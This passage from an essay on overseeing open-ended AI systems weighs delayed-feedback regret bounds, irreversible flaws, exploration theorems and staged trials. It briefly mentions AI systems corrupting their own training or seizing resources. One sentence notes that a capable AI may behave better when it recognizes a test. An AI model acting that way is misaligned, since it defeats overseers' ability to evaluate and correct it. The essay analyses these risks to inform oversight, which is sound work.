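Suppose that ρ is 1, k is 10 and the constant is 1. After 10,000 decisions the shortfall is at most 1,000, or 0.1 per decision. After a million decisions it is at most 10,000, or 0.01 per decision. The bound on the total keeps growing, but the average shortfall shrinks towards zero.

This is a goal rather than a proven property of present-day AI. Standard theorems guarantee something similar when the training problem is convex, which roughly means that training can't get stuck in a solution that is best only among those nearby. Neural network training doesn't meet this condition, and Christiano's reasons for expecting neural networks to behave similarly are informal.

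Research on delayed feedback supports the idea in a simpler setting. A learner repeatedly chooses among options and finds out only later how much each choice cost. Its regret is the total expected cost of its choices minus what the best single option would have cost. Schlisselberg, Zhang and Mansour (2026), in *Near-Optimal Stochastic Linear Bandits with Delay*, study options described by n features, so that a result for one option is also informative about others. No single cost can exceed 1. If the delay doesn't depend on the cost, they prove that, up to a constant factor, the regret after T rounds with K options is at most

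√(nT log(KT)) + the average delay of the slowest option

The delay term doesn't depend on the number of rounds. An average delay of 180 rounds adds roughly 180 to the learner's total loss, whether it plays for a thousand rounds or a million. Over a million rounds, that is 0.00018 a round. Intuitively, the learner may repeat a bad choice about 180 times before it sees the first result, but each repetition adds at most 1 to the loss. *Improved Best-of-Both-Worlds Regret for Bandits with Delayed Feedback* (2025) summarizes similar earlier findings, in which the loss from delay depends on how many results are outstanding and not on how long the learner plays.

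These results assume that each option's losses come from a fixed distribution, whereas an open-ended system keeps changing. *Online Learning under Delayed Feedback* (Joulani, György and Szepesvári, 2013) also considers losses that can change arbitrarily from round to round, in which case a delay multiplies the regret. If a learner's regret without delay is at most √T, the paper's method guarantees regret of at most √(T × (delay + 1)). Over 10,000 rounds, a delay of 99 rounds raises the guarantee from 100 to 1,000. The average regret per round still shrinks over time, but a tenfold increase is considerable. Regret is also measured against the best single option in hindsight, which may be a low standard if better artifacts keep appearing.

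The worst mistakes may also take longest to show. Passengers complain about an aircraft's uncomfortable seats on the first day, while a fatigue crack may take years to appear. Schlisselberg and colleagues prove that when the delay depends on the loss, the extra regret in their setting can grow with the square root of the number of features, so with 100 features it could be about ten times as large.

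All these guarantees depend on a limit to the loss from one mistake. If a single choice can cause a loss of 2,000 instead of 1, the extra loss grows from 180 to 360,000, and the theorem, though still true, is no longer very reassuring.

Christiano doesn't think low-stakes decisions are necessarily safe, either. His condition requires that AI systems can't quickly corrupt their own training or seize resources from people. Even then, he warns, a situation could get worse in a thousand small steps, none of which people understood. Low stakes give an overseer time to correct mistakes, but the overseer still has to recognize them, so the judgment premise is still needed after deployment.

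### What a flaw costs, and whether to wait

An example shows why reversibility matters. Suppose an artifact brings in $10 million a month if it is sound. There is a 5% chance that it has a flaw, and the overseer needs six months of study to find out. The overseer can allow its use at once or wait for the result.

Using the artifact at once gains 60 over the six months if it is sound. It has a 95% chance of being sound, so the expected gain is 57. The expected loss depends on what the flaw does.

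| | Flaw costs 20 a month until withdrawal | Flaw costs 2,000 once and for all |
|---|---|---|
| Expected gain from a sound artifact | 57 | 57 |
| Expected loss from a flawed one | 6 | 100 |
| Value of using it at once | +51 | −43 |

Waiting is worth 0 over the same six months, so the overseer should allow the artifact at once in the first case and wait in the second, even though the chance of a flaw is the same in both. If the damage stops on withdrawal, waiting is better only when the chance of a flaw is above one in three. That threshold falls to 2.9% if the flaw causes a loss of 2,000.

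A flaw that people could reverse in principle may still do serious harm if they are slow to reverse it. In the first case, each month before withdrawal adds 1 to the expected loss. If airlines had come to depend on the artifact and it took more than 57 months to withdraw, the expected loss would exceed the gain of 57 from starting early, so waiting would be better even if the mistake had looked minor.

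The overseer may not know which kind of flaw to expect, as Croy's objection suggests. In that case, immediate use is worth 51 − 94r, where r is the chance that a flaw, if there is one, does the irreversible damage. Waiting is better if r is above about 54%. This threshold is useful if the overseer can estimate r, but for a truly novel artifact the estimate may be little more than a guess.

Economists call the advantage of keeping a choice open option value. In 1974 Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed that an irreversible choice, such as building on wild land, has a hidden disadvantage because it prevents people from acting on what they learn later. This holds even if they care only about expected values. In the example with the irreversible flaw, waiting gives up an expected 57 in benefits, but the study avoids an expected loss of 100 by keeping a flawed artifact out of use. The difference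 is the 43 in the table.

The economists Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman apply similar reasoning to whole technologies, including generative AI. In their model, society learns about a technology's dangers over time, and the best policy is to adopt it gradually. If the possible damage is large and grows with the technology's productivity, faster progress is a reason to adopt it more slowly, because a mistake would do more damage. Firms that don't bear all the damage may not adopt it at the best pace for society.

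Waiting has option value only if the overseer learns something in the meantime. If only use would reveal the flaw, a six-month delay reduces the expected gain by 57 without reducing the expected loss. The overseer then has to choose between using the artifact and never using it. If a sound artifact would stay useful for five years, the expected gain from using it is 570 and the expected loss from the irreversible flaw is 100, so using it is better than never using it by an expected 470.

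That may be acceptable for one artifact if the 2,000 is money that someone can afford to lose. It is much less acceptable if nobody could recover from the loss, because an open-ended system keeps producing artifacts. If each has an independent 5% chance of an irreversible flaw and the overseer accepts fifty on the same reasoning, the chance that at least one has such a flaw is about 92%.

### Why nobody can safely try everything

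A theorem about AI agents supports a similar point much more generally. In *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) consider an agent that at each step takes an action, makes an observation and receives a reward between 0 and 1. Its environment can be anything whose probabilities a computer could calculate, including one with traps the agent can never leave.

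The value of a policy is its average expected future reward, with distant rewards counting for less, so the highest possible value is 1. An agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if, in every such environment, the value of its policy approaches the best value achievable from its current situation, with probability 1. This requirement is weak in one respect, because an agent in a trap counts as optimal if nothing it could do there would help.

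The theorem needs one assumption about the agent's true environment: no course of action has a value that approaches 1, so the agent can't find a way to receive almost the maximum reward forever. Cohen and colleagues call this the No Heaven Assumption. Under it, they prove that for any event, with probability 1, a strongly asymptotically optimal agent either makes the event happen or loses access to it.

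Cohen and colleagues say an event stays accessible if some recognizable kind of situation keeps recurring forever, and following a single computable plan for a fixed number of steps from any such situation would cause the event with probability greater than some fixed ε above zero. The event can be the agent's own destruction. If destruction becomes inaccessible, they call the agent incapacitated, because an advanced agent in the real world would have to lose a great deal of its ability before it could no longer destroy itself. They note that even a pen gives a person the ability to do so.

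The proof relies on the requirement that the agent do well in every environment. Suppose the agent has tried a dangerous plan a hundred times and never tries it again. In some possible environment that matches everything it has seen, the 101st attempt would bring the maximum reward forever, so an agent that never makes that attempt would not be optimal there. To keep its guarantee, the agent has to keep trying every plan forever. If each attempt carries a 1% chance of destruction, the chance of surviving 500 attempts is about 0.7%, and it approaches zero as the attempts continue.

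They also prove a slightly weaker version for agents that only have to become optimal on average over time, since such agents may neglect rare situations. In this version, the event either happens or becomes inaccessible from situations that make up a lasting share of the agent's experience.

Learning from deployment doesn't always end in disaster. No overseer demands the best possible result in every imaginable world, and overseers can use what they already know to rule out most of those worlds. Engineers, for example, don't have to keep overloading wings in case one attempt turns out well. But the theorem gives reason to doubt that an overseer who keeps trying things will eventually find the best ones and remain able to use them. An overseer who avoids actions that could be disastrous may never learn whether one of them was the best.

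Cohen and colleagues show that a more cautious agent, which weighs the probabilities of different environments, may stop exploring because it decides that another experiment isn't worthwhile. They also propose an agent called Mentee, which leaves exploration to a mentor, such as a human expert. Over time, Mentee performs at least as well as the mentor and asks for help less and less often, provided it gives little weight to the very distant future. Mentee isn't guaranteed to find the best policy, and its safety depends on the mentor's.

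Novel artifacts make this remedy harder to apply. Hughes and colleagues call open-ended search "an ambitiously aggressive form of exploration" and hope that methods for safe exploration can help. Cohen and colleagues list one such method, which is to take only actions that will probably lead to situations like those already seen. A system under that rule would have trouble producing anything very new. A mentor is also less help with an artifact that no person has used. Taking only steps that the agent can probably reverse fits open-ended systems better, but someone has to know which steps those are.

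### Learning from small trials

Overseers can try an artifact on a small scale before releasing it to everyone, rather than only studying it on paper. A study of research ideas shows how much a trial can reveal that reading can't.

In *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025), 43 researchers each carried out a randomly assigned idea for a project on language models. The idea came from either a human expert or an AI system based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The researchers spent 103 hours on average and each wrote a short paper, which experts reviewed without knowing where the idea had come from. Other experts had already scored the same ideas as written proposals. The scores are out of 10.

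| | Proposal | Finished project |
|---|---|---|
| Human ideas, effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 |
| AI ideas, effectiveness | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Human ideas, overall | 4.60 | 3.97 |
| AI ideas, overall | 5.38 | 3.41 |

The AI ideas scored clearly higher than the human ideas as written proposals, but their scores fell far more after the projects were carried out. They finished below the human ideas, though that difference could be due to chance. For most measures, the scores before and after correlated only weakly, so the first reviewers hadn't been good at predicting which projects would succeed.

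The reviewers' comments help explain why. People who read the proposals often assumed the method would work. One wrote that a paper's worth was "entirely dependent on how the experiments turn out". Those who read the finished projects could see the results, and also noticed missing comparisons and high computing costs that earlier reviewers had overlooked. In six projects, the researchers had used automatic evaluations instead of the human ones the AI had proposed, but leaving those projects out didn't change the conclusion.

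The ideas all concerned ways of prompting language models, and current AI systems may propose better ideas. The finished projects' scores are also still opinions. Even so, the study is good evidence that careful readers can misjudge an idea in ways that only carrying it out will correct. It is also encouraging that the researchers could test the ideas on computers without deploying anything. A bad idea wasted about a hundred hours of work, which suggests that a contained trial may provide some of the evidence that seems to need deployment.

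Staged release applies the same approach to artifacts whose effects do reach the outside world. An overseer first allows use on a small scale, then expands it if nothing goes wrong. In the worked example, suppose that only use can reveal the flaw that causes a loss of 2,000, and the overseer allows 1% of normal use for six months. If gains and losses shrink in proportion, the expected gain is 0.57 and the expected loss is 1. The overseer learns what it needs to know at an expected net loss of 0.43, compared with 43 at full scale.

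A small trial lowers the expected loss only if the damage shrinks with the size of the trial. One leaked infectious organism may start the same epidemic whether it comes from one laboratory or a hundred. If a trial at 1% scale still risks the full 2,000, its expected gain is 0.57 and its expected loss is 100. An overseer therefore needs to know something about how an artifact could do harm before deciding that a small trial is safe.

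Small trials also miss rare flaws. If an aircraft fails once in 10,000 flights, a trial of 1,000 flights has less than a 10% chance of including a failure. The overseer would need about 30,000 flights for a 95% chance. If airlines then made a million flights a year, the flaw could cause about a hundred failures annually. A six-month trial also can't reveal a flaw that first appears in the tenth year.

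Some effects don't exist on a small scale. A few hundred cars in 1908 wouldn't have produced smog, so watching them closely wouldn't have revealed the problem. A trading program may be harmless when one bank uses it but cause a crash when every bank does. In such cases each expansion is a new experiment, including the last one, which involves everyone.

Simulation avoids these dangers and lets an overseer test thousands of flights in an afternoon or create conditions too risky to try in the air. But nearly any design can look good in a simulation that leaves out enough of the real world's complications. The simulator that never produced ice on only one wing had this flaw, and one that omits the soil around the airport won't reveal that the new fuel damages that soil. A capable AI system may also recognize that it is being tested and behave better than it otherwise would, so an overseer can't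 assume it will behave as well outside the simulation.

The tests need secure boundaries, as the Medicare and Philadelphia incidents show. A trial that can affect other people's systems is already a deployment, and the people it affects haven't agreed to take part.

While an overseer runs a six-month trial of one artifact, an open-ended system, unlike an ordinary product, may produce many more that differ from it in important ways. Overseers can run trials side by side, but if a system issues 50 artifacts a week, about 1,300 six-month trials will be under way at once. If something goes wrong in a hospital that is trying out a new drug, scheduling program and diagnostic test at the same time, its staff may not be able to tell which one to withdraw.
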